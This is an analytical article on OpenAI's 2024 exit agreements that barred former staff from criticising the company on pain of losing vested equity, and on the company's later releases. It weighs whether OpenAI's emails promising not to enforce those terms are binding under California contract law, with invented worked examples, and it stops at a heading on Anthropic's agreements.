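# OpenAI's 2024 release of former staff from nondisparagement agreements, and whether a promise not to enforce is enough

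## What did OpenAI's exit agreements require, and how did equity enforce them?

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticised the company, risked losing equity they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. Within a week OpenAI had apologised and begun telling former staff that it would release them from the promise or would not enforce it. Critics said these assurances would protect former staff only if they bound the company.

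Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, had just left the company when the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* on 17 May. Leike's first public statement was only "I resigned", and Piper's article offered a reason why former staff said so little. She had seen the exit agreement, which OpenAI titled "General Release". Its nondisparagement clause forbade the signatory to criticise the company, even with true or public information. The agreement also forbade the signatory to admit that it existed. Staff had already signed a separate confidentiality agreement on joining, which covers the company's internal information.

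### Equity that only the company could turn into cash

Technology start-ups commonly pay staff partly in equity, a stake in the company. Employees earn it by staying for an agreed time, and the part they have earned is "vested". Most people in the industry regard vested equity as pay they have already earned, like last month's wages. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the founding contract of a company that held staff equity, set the vesting schedule. Nothing vested during the first year. A quarter of the grant vested on the first anniversary, and the rest vested in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. Someone who left after 30 months would have vested 25% plus 18/36 of the remaining 75%, or 62.5% of the grant. OpenAI has since dropped the one-year wait, as Walker (2025) noted in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting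 Cliff for Employees*.

Instead of the usual stock units or options, staff received profit participation units (PPUs), which Sherwood News likened to "profit interest units", a form of pay that resembles equity. A PPU was a claim on future profits, and OpenAI warned on the first page of the 2023 contract that the company "may never make a profit".

PPU holders could not transfer units without OpenAI's consent, whereas shareholders in a listed company can sell on any trading day. In practice, PPU holders waited for a tender offer, a sale that a private company organises so that staff and former staff can sell to investors. An early one took months to negotiate, according to Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. Fortune (2024) reported that in a later round, in December 2024, about 400 current and former employees could sell up to $1.6 billion of stock to the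 Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 a share, provided they had received it more than two years before. That averages up to $4 million each. Andrew Ho, a researcher, left in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after a stock market listing. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that they were a "huge proportion" of his net worth.

The 2023 contract gave the manager, an OpenAI entity, full control over tender offers, including their timing, price, number of units and, most importantly here, who could take part.

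### From a release of claims to a ban on criticism

Under section 7.5(c) of the 2023 equity contract, a departing member had 60 days to sign "a general release of claims" against the company. If they did not sign, the company would cancel their units, including vested ones, and could demand the return of profits already paid on them.

In ordinary legal use, a departing employee who signs a general release gives up the right to sue over things that have already happened. A new recruit who read the clause carefully could reasonably have expected to sign only that. But the same section required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so the recruit had in effect agreed to sign a document that OpenAI would write later. The section protected a few of the employee's rights, such as claims over the company's later conduct, but set no limit on what else the company might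 add.

Employees who resigned received a letter repeating the 60-day condition, along with the exit agreement. The version OpenAI (2024) used that year contains a broad waiver of claims, including those for discrimination, unpaid wages and retaliation against whistleblowers, to the extent the law allows. Several later paragraphs impose terms that go beyond a waiver.

The nondisparagement clause in paragraph 14 requires the employee to refrain from "any disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made to third parties in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It makes no exception for true statements, which can be disparaging even though they cannot be defamatory. It also has no end date, which is why Piper described it as a lifelong ban. It covers OpenAI's officers, directors, investors and lawyers as well as the company, so criticism of the chief executive,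 Sam Altman, would count. There are exceptions for court orders and for rights that an employee cannot sign away, including the right under US labour law to act together with colleagues. Elsewhere, the document preserves the employee's right to give information to government agencies.

Paragraph 10 requires the employee to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, and makes the employee liable if any of them talks. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that outsiders could easily take a former employee's silence as a sign that the person had nothing critical to say. The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, some of whom had gone on to evaluate AI systems or make AI policy for governments.

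Under paragraph 11, a signatory who broke these terms would be liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no ceiling. If OpenAI proved the breach, it could also take back the equity and recover its legal fees. Disputes would go to private arbitration in San Francisco. The parties could amend the agreement only in writing, and both had to sign.

Contract law usually requires consideration, something of value given in return for a promise. The consideration in paragraph 1 is that the employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date". OpenAI was offering equity the employee had already earned in exchange for new promises. Employers who want a departing employee's signature more often offer extra severance pay, and when the first rumours about OpenAI circulated on LessWrong, one commenter assumed that the equity at stake must be unvested, then posted a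 correction.

### The dispute over "interference"

Paragraph 14 opens with another promise, "not to interfere with OpenAI's relationship with" its current or prospective employees, founders, portfolio companies, suppliers, vendors or investors. The LessWrong post interprets this as forbidding any "actions which might make the company less valuable". On that reading, a former employee now working for a regulator could breach the agreement by backing a costly rule, even without criticizing the company.

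Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been bound by one of these agreements and still had a financial interest in the company, objected that this was a wild misreading. He read the sentence as barring people from taking OpenAI's business relationships, for instance by luring away its staff or suppliers. The writers answered that "interference" in contracts usually covers anything that disrupts or damages a business, and that the sentence was broad enough to cover the company's valuation. On 1 June 2024 they added a note saying they were not lawyers and might be wrong.

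The wording supports Hilton's reading. The sentence protects relationships with listed groups of people and does not mention profits or value in general. Paragraph 11 also supports his reading, because it penalises breaches of "non-solicitation" obligations (promises not to poach staff or clients), and the sentence on interference is the only part of the leaked form that could plausibly contain one. But the list includes investors, so someone who warned an investor off OpenAI might have breached the sentence under either reading. The dispute matters little for ordinary public criticism, which the nondisparagement clause already covered.

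### Pressure to sign

Vox published Piper's second article, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), on 22 May. By then she had hundreds of pages of documents: exit letters and agreements, emails between the company and departing employees, and the 2023 equity contract, which Altman had signed. Other executives had signed the exit papers.

In two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit agreement expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to have it reviewed, and a company representative replied that it "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

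Two cases are a small sample, but the deadline was written into the leaked form, where paragraph 24 makes the agreement void unless the employee signs within seven days. The 60 days in the equity contract therefore gave employees less time than it seemed, because after the first week they needed OpenAI to reissue the agreement before their units lapsed. The form also has employees acknowledge being advised to consult a lawyer and declare that they signed without duress.

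After one former employee declined to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI changed the threat. It no longer relied on cancelling his units, but told him in later documents that without a signature, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or other chances to sell. The change makes little difference to someone holding PPUs, because they can't get money from equity they can't sell. But it mattered considerably to OpenAI, which could shut a person out of every sale and still truthfully state that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

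Piper asked whether the company had used this tactic or planned to. A spokesperson answered that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. The spokesperson did not say what would happen to someone who had refused to sign, and Piper could not establish who had authorised the threat. The threat could be carried out, because the 2023 contract let the manager choose the sellers in each tender offer. The contract also let the company remove a member whose continued membership it judged, in good faith, to be materially adverse to its interests, and then cancel that person's units at its "sole and absolute discretion".

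### What each choice would cost

An invented example compares the threats. Suppose an employee leaves with vested units worth $2 million, and OpenAI holds one tender offer a year in which each holder may sell a quarter of the original stake, or $500,000. Suppose also that winning an arbitration against a critic would get OpenAI $300,000 in damages and $200,000 in legal fees. The table shows the position after one year, excluding the employee's own legal costs.

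| The employee's choice | OpenAI's response | Units left | Cash received or owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs and stays silent | Allows the sale | $1.5 million | $500,000 received |
| Refuses to sign | Cancels the units | $0 | $0 |
| Refuses to sign | Bars the employee from tender offers | $2 million, unsaleable for now | $0 |
| Signs, sells nothing, then criticises | Wins in arbitration | $0 | $500,000 owed |

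Exclusion from tender offers is milder than cancellation, but how much milder depends on the employee's chance of ever selling the units some other way, such as after a stock market listing. An employee who puts that chance at one in two should value the units at about $1 million, before any discount for the wait. If the chance is one in ten, that value falls to $200,000, and exclusion is nearly as strong a threat as cancellation.

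An employee who refused to sign could lose at most $2 million and remained free to criticise OpenAI. Signing and then criticising the company could cost $2.5 million in this example, and in principle more, because the damages had no cap. The agreement was therefore riskiest for people who signed in a hurry and only later found they had criticisms to make.

Some signatories never made this calculation. One commented on the LessWrong post that it had probably never occurred to them that OpenAI could take back their equity or block its sale. As far as they could remember, financial penalties had not influenced their decisions, and they had cared more about having a reputation for keeping agreements. They had also assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. By 2024 they had sold all their equity, but they had to wait for occasional tender offers to do so, and OpenAI had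 refused to let them donate it or give it to a colleague in the meantime.

### The employee who refused

Daniel Kokotajlo weighed the choice and did not sign the exit agreement. He resigned in or before April 2024, after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence. *OpenAI*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, lists him among seven safety researchers who had quit or been fired within six months.

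Kokotajlo explained his decision on LessWrong, in a thread that simeon_c had started to ask whether donors should compensate him. He wrote that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He found the equity hard to value but thought it "probably would have been about 85%" of his family's net worth. When another user asked what he meant, he clarified that the total included the equity, so giving it up left the family with about 15%. By his estimate, the equity was worth between five and six times everything they had left. Refusing to sign left him only partly free to speak, because the confidentiality agreement from his first day still bound him.

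By the time Piper's first article appeared, Kokotajlo had said publicly that he had surrendered his equity. OpenAI's spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested units, and on 23 May the company wrote to former employees that this held "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). If that was accurate, Kokotajlo still had his units. He had refused to sign believing that the company would cancel them, as its paperwork provided, and keeping them did not guarantee that he could take part in the next tender offer.

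## What did OpenAI promise, and who was freed?

OpenAI's first public answer helped people who, like Kokotajlo, had refused to sign, but did little for those who had signed. On 17 May 2024 a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign the exit agreement. The agreement also let OpenAI take equity back from people who signed and later criticised the company, and the spokesperson promised nothing about them. Taken literally, the statement meant that signatories had given up the right to criticise OpenAI to protect equity they would have kept anyway.

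### The public statements

On 18 May, Altman repeated the promise about people who do not sign in a post on X. He added that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", which on a natural reading also covers people who sign and then speak out. Some readers were less sure, because OpenAI paid its staff in PPUs and Altman had not said that these counted as equity. He also wrote that staff had been fixing the exit paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him and "we'll fix that too".

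The post did not release anyone from the nondisparagement clause. Former employees who wanted to be released had to ask the chief executive, whom the clause protected from criticism, and asking would have hinted that they had something critical to say.

On 22 May, OpenAI first promised to end the obligation itself. It told Vox that it was contacting former employees "who signed a standard exit agreement" and that it "releases them from nondisparagement obligations". In a statement that evening, the company promised never to take away vested equity and said it was removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork. It also said it was releasing former staff from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

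The news channel CNBC printed a slightly different text, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements* quoted. Vox printed "we're releasing former employees", where CNBC had "we'll release" them. A former employee could take Vox's wording to mean that the obligation had already ended, but would have waited for a further notice after reading CNBC's. Neither version mentioned the clause that forbade signatories to reveal the agreement's terms. Piper called the statement "a huge step forward" but also wanted OpenAI to promise not to bar critics, or people who had refused to sign, from selling their equity.

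### The emails of 23 May

The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees individually. The memo that CNBC saw reminded them that they "may have been informed" that they had to sign a general release to keep their "Vested Units". It said OpenAI had not cancelled any units and would not, whether or not the person had signed. The promise therefore covered PPUs, which had been in doubt, because OpenAI's exit letters used "units" for the same equity. Bloomberg, which also reviewed a message, understood the promise to cover people who spoke out about the company. That closed the gap in the 17 May statement, at least for cancellation.

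Andrew Carr, who left OpenAI in 2021, posted the full memo on X with the comment "I guess that settles that", according to BW People's *OpenAI Ends Non-Disparagement Clause For Employees*. Someone replied asking whether it was legally binding. Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange on thezvi and noticed that OpenAI was also declining to enforce the non-solicitation provisions.

Other recipients described their emails in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, and the wording varied:

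| Recipient | OpenAI's wording | Terms covered | Self-concealing clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed commenter, quoting "the emails" | It "does not intend to enforce the Agreement" | The whole exit agreement | Covered, on the commenter's reading |
| Employee from 2017, who had no equity | It "is releasing you" | Nondisparagement and non-solicitation provisions only | Still in force |
| Beth Barnes, who had held equity | It would release her; it "does not intend to enforce" similar terms elsewhere | The same two provisions, in the exit agreement and in other documents she had signed | Not mentioned |

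The 2017 employee worked at OpenAI when it was still purely a nonprofit, and their exit agreement contained no threat to equity. They suggested that people who left after OpenAI introduced equity in 2019 had received different agreements and so different emails. Carr's case fits this explanation, since he left in 2021 and his memo used the language of non-enforcement. Barnes's case fits less well. She is head of research at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and had sold her OpenAI equity in 2023. Yet OpenAI told her that it would release her from the two provisions in the exit agreement, and promised non-enforcement only for her other documents. She also understood that it had released some people from the entire agreement. The year of departure therefore cannot fully explain who received which wording.

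OpenAI released the 2017 employee outright, but only from two provisions. It told others that it did "not intend to enforce the Agreement", a weaker assurance that covered every term, including the one on secrecy.

These differences make Mowshowitz's later criticism too broad. In June 2024 he wrote on thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, that OpenAI had not promised to revoke the agreements and had "simply said it did not 'intend to enforce' them". That was accurate for people who received the weaker email. But on 22 May OpenAI had publicly promised a release, and it explicitly told at least one person that it was releasing them.

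### Why outsiders could not count the people released

The 2017 employee wanted to announce their release as soon as the email arrived, but noticed that they were still forbidden to acknowledge that the agreement had existed. Even saying "I used to be bound by a non-disparagement agreement, but now I'm not" would have broken that rule. They asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission and spoke publicly only after receiving it. They conceded that they might have been unusually cautious, but others who read their emails as carefully could have stayed silent for the same reason.

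The canaries post was an attempt to get around this problem. It borrowed from the warrant canary, an internet company's notice that it has never received a secret order for its customers' data. If such an order arrives, the company takes the notice down, and readers can guess why. The post included an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff, compiled partly from data supplied by the website AI Watch, and asked anyone who was not under the obligations to comment or email so that a public spreadsheet could be updated. Unlike a true warrant canary, the scheme required no statement in advance. If enough former staff said they were free, the silence of the rest would become more noticeable.

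The post counted only five people, out of 500 or more possible signatories, who had publicly said they had been released. It concluded that OpenAI had probably not sent the emails to everyone.

Five out of 500 is 1%, but very little can be inferred from that about how many people OpenAI released. The spreadsheet would have shown five names if the company had released all 500 and 1% had chosen to say so, or if it had released only those five and all of them had said so. The 500 also included people who had never signed. The writers had to remove three AI policy and safety specialists from their list of prominent former staff for that reason, and Barnes because OpenAI had released her. The count is also uncertain because a footnote gives seven as the total number who had reported not being under the terms, but names four who were never bound, which would make nine with the five released.

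Hilton had told the writers that they were misreading the clause on interference. He also doubted that former employees' silence meant they had not been released. OpenAI had told him of his own release, and he believed that most former employees were in the same position. He thought few had said so because some legal ambiguity remained, because they were still deciding what to say, or because they did not want to be publicly associated with controversy. He added that most had no wish to disparage OpenAI anyway.

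Piper replied in the comments with better evidence. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before OpenAI sent its emails, and all of them later told her they had been released. Many others she contacted afterwards said the same. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and had not received an email. People who had signed earlier did not reliably get one, but in every case she knew of, OpenAI released them when they wrote to human resources. Nobody had told her they were still bound, though she had published a number for confidential messages.

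The earlier contacts are the most informative evidence here, because Piper had found them before anyone knew whom OpenAI would release. If OpenAI had left half of all signatories bound, the chance that six picked at random would all be free would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If it had left one in ten bound, the chance would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Piper's six were not a random sample, since they had been willing to talk to a journalist. But that probably strengthens her case, because a company that wanted to keep its most likely critics quiet would have had reason not to release people like them. Her evidence makes it very unlikely that OpenAI left a large share of signatories bound, but it doesn't rule out that the company left a few bound.

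One commenter still worried about this. They were surprised that so few former employees in policy and evaluation jobs had said they were free to criticise OpenAI, since an active promise not to do so ought to disqualify someone from such work. Piper guessed that OpenAI had released all the people named in the post, if they had ever signed, but acknowledged that she did not know whether they had signed.

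### People with mutual agreements

OpenAI's statement of 22 May released former employees from their nondisparagement obligations, except those with a mutual agreement, in which the company and the departing person each promise not to criticise the other. Bloomberg therefore reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of former employees.

OpenAI did not say who was in the group. Piper wrote that it included Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. Hilton's "strong guess" was that it covered only the people who originally left for Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people. Either way, the group was small, but its members knew a lot about OpenAI and some ran a competitor.

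OpenAI could have released former staff with mutual agreements from their promise not to disparage it, while still keeping its own promise not to disparage them. Its choice not to was defensible, because people senior enough to negotiate a promise in return had more say over the terms than an employee with seven days to sign a standard form. But it meant that when a former executive said nothing critical about OpenAI, outsiders could not tell whether a mutual agreement was the reason.

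### What executives knew

How much a former employee should trust an informal email depends partly on how candid its senders had been about the agreements. In his post of 18 May, Altman wrote of the provision on cancelling equity, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a similar account in a message leaked to Vox. He wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and added, "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me." Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May.

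The documents Vox published are hard to reconcile with these accounts. Altman had signed the equity contract on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on its last page were his. Kwon, who was also the company's general counsel according to Business Insider, had signed an exit letter that made signing a release a condition of keeping vested units. Lightcap had signed the exit agreement, and he signed papers with the same kind of terms as late as 29 April 2024, which by Kwon's dating was about a week after the team had noticed the problem.

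Altman's signature does not prove that he knew about the ban on criticism. The equity contract required a "general release of claims", and he could have read that clause without knowing what else the company's lawyers had put in the release. But his denial was about the cancellation of equity, which the contract he signed plainly allowed. The charitable explanation is that he signed a long corporate document without studying it, as chief executives often do. When Vox asked how the clauses had got there without his knowledge, OpenAI sent an apology from Kwon that did not answer the question.

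Even if Altman did not know what his contracts allowed OpenAI to do to its staff, former employees have little reason to rely on an email, because he might know equally little about how the company would use those contracts later. Kokotajlo welcomed the promised changes in a statement on 4 June 2024, which thezvi reproduced, but it worried him that the leaders who had approved the old policies now denied knowing about them.

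Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, made the most direct accusation in a declaration filed in federal court in April 2025. He and eleven other former employees, including Hilton and Kokotajlo, were asking to be heard in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the nondisparagement agreements and how involved he was (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Markov inferred that Altman was probably also lying to staff about other important matters, including how sincerely OpenAI was committed to its charter.

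Markov worked for a competitor, which is a reason for caution, but he told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. His accusation carries more weight than an outsider's, but in the passages Goldman quoted, he offers no new document to support his conclusion about Altman. OpenAI did not comment directly on his allegation.

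At the 2026 trial of Musk's case, lawyers examined Altman's honesty at length. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman defended himself on the stand as an honest and trustworthy businessperson (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Murati's testimony is relevant to whether to take Altman at his word in general, but it added nothing about the exit agreements. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*). Those claims were about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a profit-making business, so the verdict did not settle what Altman had known about the threats to his employees' equity.

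## Does a promise not to enforce protect anyone in law?

On 28 May 2024, five days after OpenAI emailed its former staff, Mowshowitz wrote that the emails were helpful and necessary but did not go far enough. As he understood it, they did not bind the company, because the two sides had not signed a new agreement and the recipients had given no consideration for the assurance. He also found the message fairly informal and could not tell whether its author had the authority to give up OpenAI's rights. Even if the message was binding, he argued, it expressed only an intention not to enforce the agreements, which OpenAI could later change.

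Before the emails went out, he had said on thezvi that OpenAI should replace the exit agreement with an ordinary release of claims, including for people who had already signed. He also wanted OpenAI to release all current and former staff unconditionally from nondisparagement, and to change its confidentiality terms so that people could at least acknowledge them.

Barnes also thought the legal status of the email she received was unclear, because the exit agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both parties.

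Mowshowitz said he was not a lawyer, and Barnes is an AI researcher. Their objections depend on California law, which governs the agreement under paragraph 23 of the form OpenAI used in 2024.

### Release, promise or intention

A company can give up a contract term in several ways, and they leave the other person with different rights:

| What the company gives | Does it need consideration? | The former employee's obligation | Can the company reverse it alone? |
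|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that it does not intend to enforce | No, because it promises nothing | Continues | Yes, unless waiver or estoppel prevents it |
| A promise not to sue | Usually | Continues, but the company would break its promise by suing | Not if the promise is binding |
| A one-sided written release | Not in California | Ends | No |
| An amendment that both sides sign | Usually, though concessions on each side can supply it | Changes as the amendment provides | No |

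Mowshowitz's point about consideration holds for most promises, but not for a written release in California. Section 1541, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets a written release extinguish an obligation "with or without new consideration". Section 1682, in Justia's *2009 California Civil Code* (2009), lets people end a whole contract in the same ways as any other obligation. OpenAI could therefore have released every signatory with a one-line letter, without asking for anything in return.

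To work as a release, the letter would have needed suitable wording. In *Release Agreement (CA)*, a practice note for lawyers, McGinity (2018) warned that a written release must expressly show an intention to extinguish the obligation, especially when the other side gives nothing for it. He cited a 1932 California appeal decision.

The email to the 2017 employee probably passes this test, because "is releasing you" is hard to read as anything but an intention to end the obligations it names. The wording "does not intend to enforce the Agreement" probably fails, because a company can decline to use a right and still keep it. Barnes's case falls in between, because by her account OpenAI said it "would" release her, which a lawyer for the company could call a promise to do something later.

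Her point about signatures is weaker against a release than against an amendment. Paragraph 19 of the exit agreement requires both parties to sign any amendment or modification. The next sentence covers waivers and doesn't require a signature, so the agreement treats giving up a right differently from changing the contract. Section 1541 doesn't require the released person to sign either. OpenAI could answer that deleting two provisions and keeping the rest is a modification, regardless of the email's wording. But section 1541 refers to "an obligation", which fits the release of a single duty. A cautious recipient could also have replied to accept the release. California recognises electronic signatures, so an exchange of emails might satisfy even paragraph 19.

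The weakest objection is that the sender may have lacked authority. If a company leads outsiders to believe that its staff can act for it, the law generally holds the company to what they do. OpenAI had announced the release publicly and confirmed it to Bloomberg on the day it sent the emails, so it would struggle to argue later that the sender had acted alone. The exit agreement also gives the human resources address as the place to send notice of a court order. But paragraph 12 requires written consent from the chief operating officer for confidential business information, so an email from human resources might not be enough for that.

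### When a company can go back on its word

People who received the weaker email could still rely on two other doctrines, waiver and estoppel. The statute on changing written contracts, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1698*, expressly allows for both.

A waiver is the deliberate surrender of a known right. It needs no consideration, but the former employee would have to show that OpenAI meant to surrender the right. OpenAI would say it had only described its plans. She could reply that a reasonable recipient would take the email to be the release OpenAI had publicly promised the day before, even though the email's wording was weaker.

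A company can sometimes withdraw a waiver. In California, Public.Law's *CA Com Code Section 2209* lets a party to a sale of goods withdraw a waiver, for the part of the contract that the other side has yet to perform, by giving reasonable notice, unless withdrawal would be unjust because the other side has materially changed position in reliance on the waiver. An arbitrator could apply this rule to an exit agreement only by analogy.

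Promissory estoppel can make a promise binding without consideration. The former employee must show that OpenAI made a clear promise and should have expected her to rely on it, that she reasonably did so, and that she would suffer an injustice if the company broke it. The phrase "does not intend" makes a clear promise difficult to show, because a statement of intention is not clearly a promise. "Will not enforce" would have made this much easier. CNBC, which had seen the memo, used "will not enforce" in its summary of the part about nondisparagement terms in other documents, but the phrase recipients quoted was "does not intend".

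OpenAI might also cite paragraph 16, in which signatories say that they have not relied on statements outside the agreement. That paragraph concerns their decision to sign, so it should not affect their reliance on an email that arrived afterwards.

### A lawsuit three years later

Maya, an invented former employee, left OpenAI in 2022, signed an agreement like the leaked form and still holds vested units worth $2 million. She receives OpenAI's email in May 2024. In July she publishes an article, based on public information, arguing that OpenAI rushes its safety tests. Three years later, new managers decide to punish her as a warning to others.

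A claim would still be in time, because California allows four years to sue over a written contract. Paragraph 17 extends the agreement to OpenAI's successors, so a company that bought OpenAI could bring the same claim. It would also be bound by any release OpenAI had given.

If Maya's email reads "is releasing you", she has a complete defence. She can show the arbitrator the email and section 1541, and argue that she had no obligation left to break. OpenAI can dispute the signatures and the sender's authority, but neither argument requires much evidence about Maya herself. But if the article mentions that she once signed a nondisparagement agreement, OpenAI could still sue under the self-concealing clause, which the email did not lift.

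If Maya's email reads "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", she has to rely on waiver and estoppel, and the case depends on whether she read the email before she published and whether she would have stayed silent without it. Someone who had already decided to publish whatever the consequences would have trouble proving that she relied on the email. Maya's best evidence would be a draft she had held back, or a message to a friend saying she now felt free to speak.

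She would have a good chance of defending the 2024 article, because she cannot take back criticism that people have already read. Her position would be much worse for anything she wrote after OpenAI told her it would start enforcing the agreement. The weaker email may therefore protect only what she has already said, whereas a release also covers what she wants to say next.

Maya would have to pay for her defence before she knew whether it had worked. Under paragraph 20, each side pays its own lawyers and half the cost of the arbitration. The arbitrator must then award fees and costs to the winner, except where the law forbids it. Suppose a full hearing costs each side $200,000 and OpenAI claims $300,000 in damages. If Maya wins, she should recover her $200,000. If she loses, she pays the damages and both sides' costs, a total of $700,000. She could also lose her $2 million in units if the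 arbitrator let OpenAI recover them despite its separate promise not to cancel vested equity.

On those figures, her worst loss is $2.7 million. If she puts her chance of losing in court at 5% with the release and 20% with the weaker email, her expected loss once OpenAI has sued is $135,000 with the release and $540,000 with the email. But if she thought in 2024 that there was only a 1% chance of a lawsuit, her expected loss from publishing was $1,350 with the release and $5,400 with the email. Her risk therefore depends on whether OpenAI would bring a case it might lose, as well as on the wording.

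### The case that the agreements were never valid

Former employees might not need OpenAI's promise. In *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a lawyer writing as Vilfredo's Ghost argued, with two caveats, that the nondisparagement terms were "completely unenforceable". Contract law generally requires both sides to understand what they are agreeing to, and a ban on criticism is not a standard part of a general release. OpenAI also needed to offer employees something new in return for their promise not to criticize it. Employers can usually offer continued employment, because most American employees have no right to keep their jobs, but these employees had already earned their equity.

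The caveats were that the employment contract might define "general release" unusually, or that OpenAI might have offered something extra, such as a promise not to disparage the employee. The lawyer was not licensed in California and had not seen the contracts, but the leaked documents help to check both caveats. The standard form includes no extra promise or benefit of the second kind.

An equity grant agreement that thezvi reproduced calls for an ordinary release of claims about "all matters relating to the Partnership" up to the employee's departure. One commenter, who was not a lawyer, suggested that departing staff could have had their own lawyers draft a release meeting that definition and ignored OpenAI's version. But the grant agreement refers to section 7.5(c) of the main equity contract, and the 2023 version of that section let OpenAI approve the release. OpenAI could therefore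 argue that employees had accepted its wording in advance. An arbitrator might well reject that argument, since the right to approve the form of a release does not obviously include the right to add a lifelong ban on criticism.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and is not a lawyer, wondered whether OpenAI had undermined its own contracts by saying that it would never have cancelled anyone's equity. If employees would have kept their units anyway, they arguably received nothing in exchange for signing. The argument is good but not decisive, because the paperwork they signed under included a threat of cancellation, and courts usually judge consideration by what the parties exchanged at the time.

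Vilfredo's Ghost was more confident about people who had not signed, and said those who had "might be screwed". Mowshowitz spoke to another lawyer, who drafted such agreements for a living and initially defended OpenAI's approach as mostly standard. That lawyer thought employees who signed without advice had themselves to blame, but thought it unfair to stretch a "release of claims" into a secret ban on criticism.

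Employment law also limits what the clause could forbid. California Government Code section 12964.5 protects disclosures about unlawful acts in the workplace, including conduct that the employee reasonably believes is unlawful. A nondisparagement clause that restricts what employees may disclose about workplace conditions must include an exception for these disclosures. The leaked form has exceptions for sexual harassment, labour rights and government investigations, but no general exception for unlawful acts, which gives Maya an argument against the clause. The statute would protect an article about illegal retaliation much more clearly than one saying that a lawful product was unsafe.

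The other is *McLaren Macomb*, a 2023 decision against a Michigan hospital by the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces US labour law. The board held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering severance on condition that employees accept broad confidentiality and nondisparagement terms. The decision protects employees' right to act together over pay and working conditions, and US labour law excludes supervisors. Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer who offered to represent OpenAI staff, noted that a ban on speech unconnected to working conditions can still be legal. The decision would therefore help Maya more if her article were about overwork on the safety team than if it were about the risks of a model. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital without endorsing the board's wider reasoning, and in 2025 the board's acting general counsel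 withdrew guidance that had interpreted the decision broadly.

Even if she defeated the nondisparagement clause, paragraph 18 would keep the rest of the agreement in force, including the secrecy term unless she had that struck out too.

Barnes reported legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, especially if OpenAI interpreted the ban on criticism strictly. She also thought that suing someone over reasonable safety criticism would be "totally against OpenAI's interests". That seems right, because a lawsuit would draw attention to the criticism and make OpenAI publicly defend a clause it had apologised for. It would also give current researchers a reason to leave, and an arbitrator might rule the standard form void.

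These arguments make it unlikely that OpenAI would sue Maya and win. They are less useful to someone deciding whether to publish, who has to act before any arbitrator has ruled. Sawyer, a commenter whom thezvi quoted, said that someone may have a sound legal argument, but the expense and risk of testing it put everyone off. Because nobody tests it, using the right seems even stranger and riskier. When someone told the canaries post's writers that the clause was open to legal attack, they replied that a better chance of winning did not remove the "huge risk and cost" of a legal battle.

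Legal advice is much cheaper than a lawsuit. A commenter on *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* guessed that a California lawyer's opinion would cost "low thousands" of dollars, though someone risking a very large liability might want a more thorough one. Another said that former OpenAI staff could afford their own lawyers. That is probably true of those who had sold equity worth millions, but less so of someone whose wealth is in units they cannot sell. The most such a person could learn from a legal opinion is that they would probably win.

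### Anthropic's promise about its own agreements

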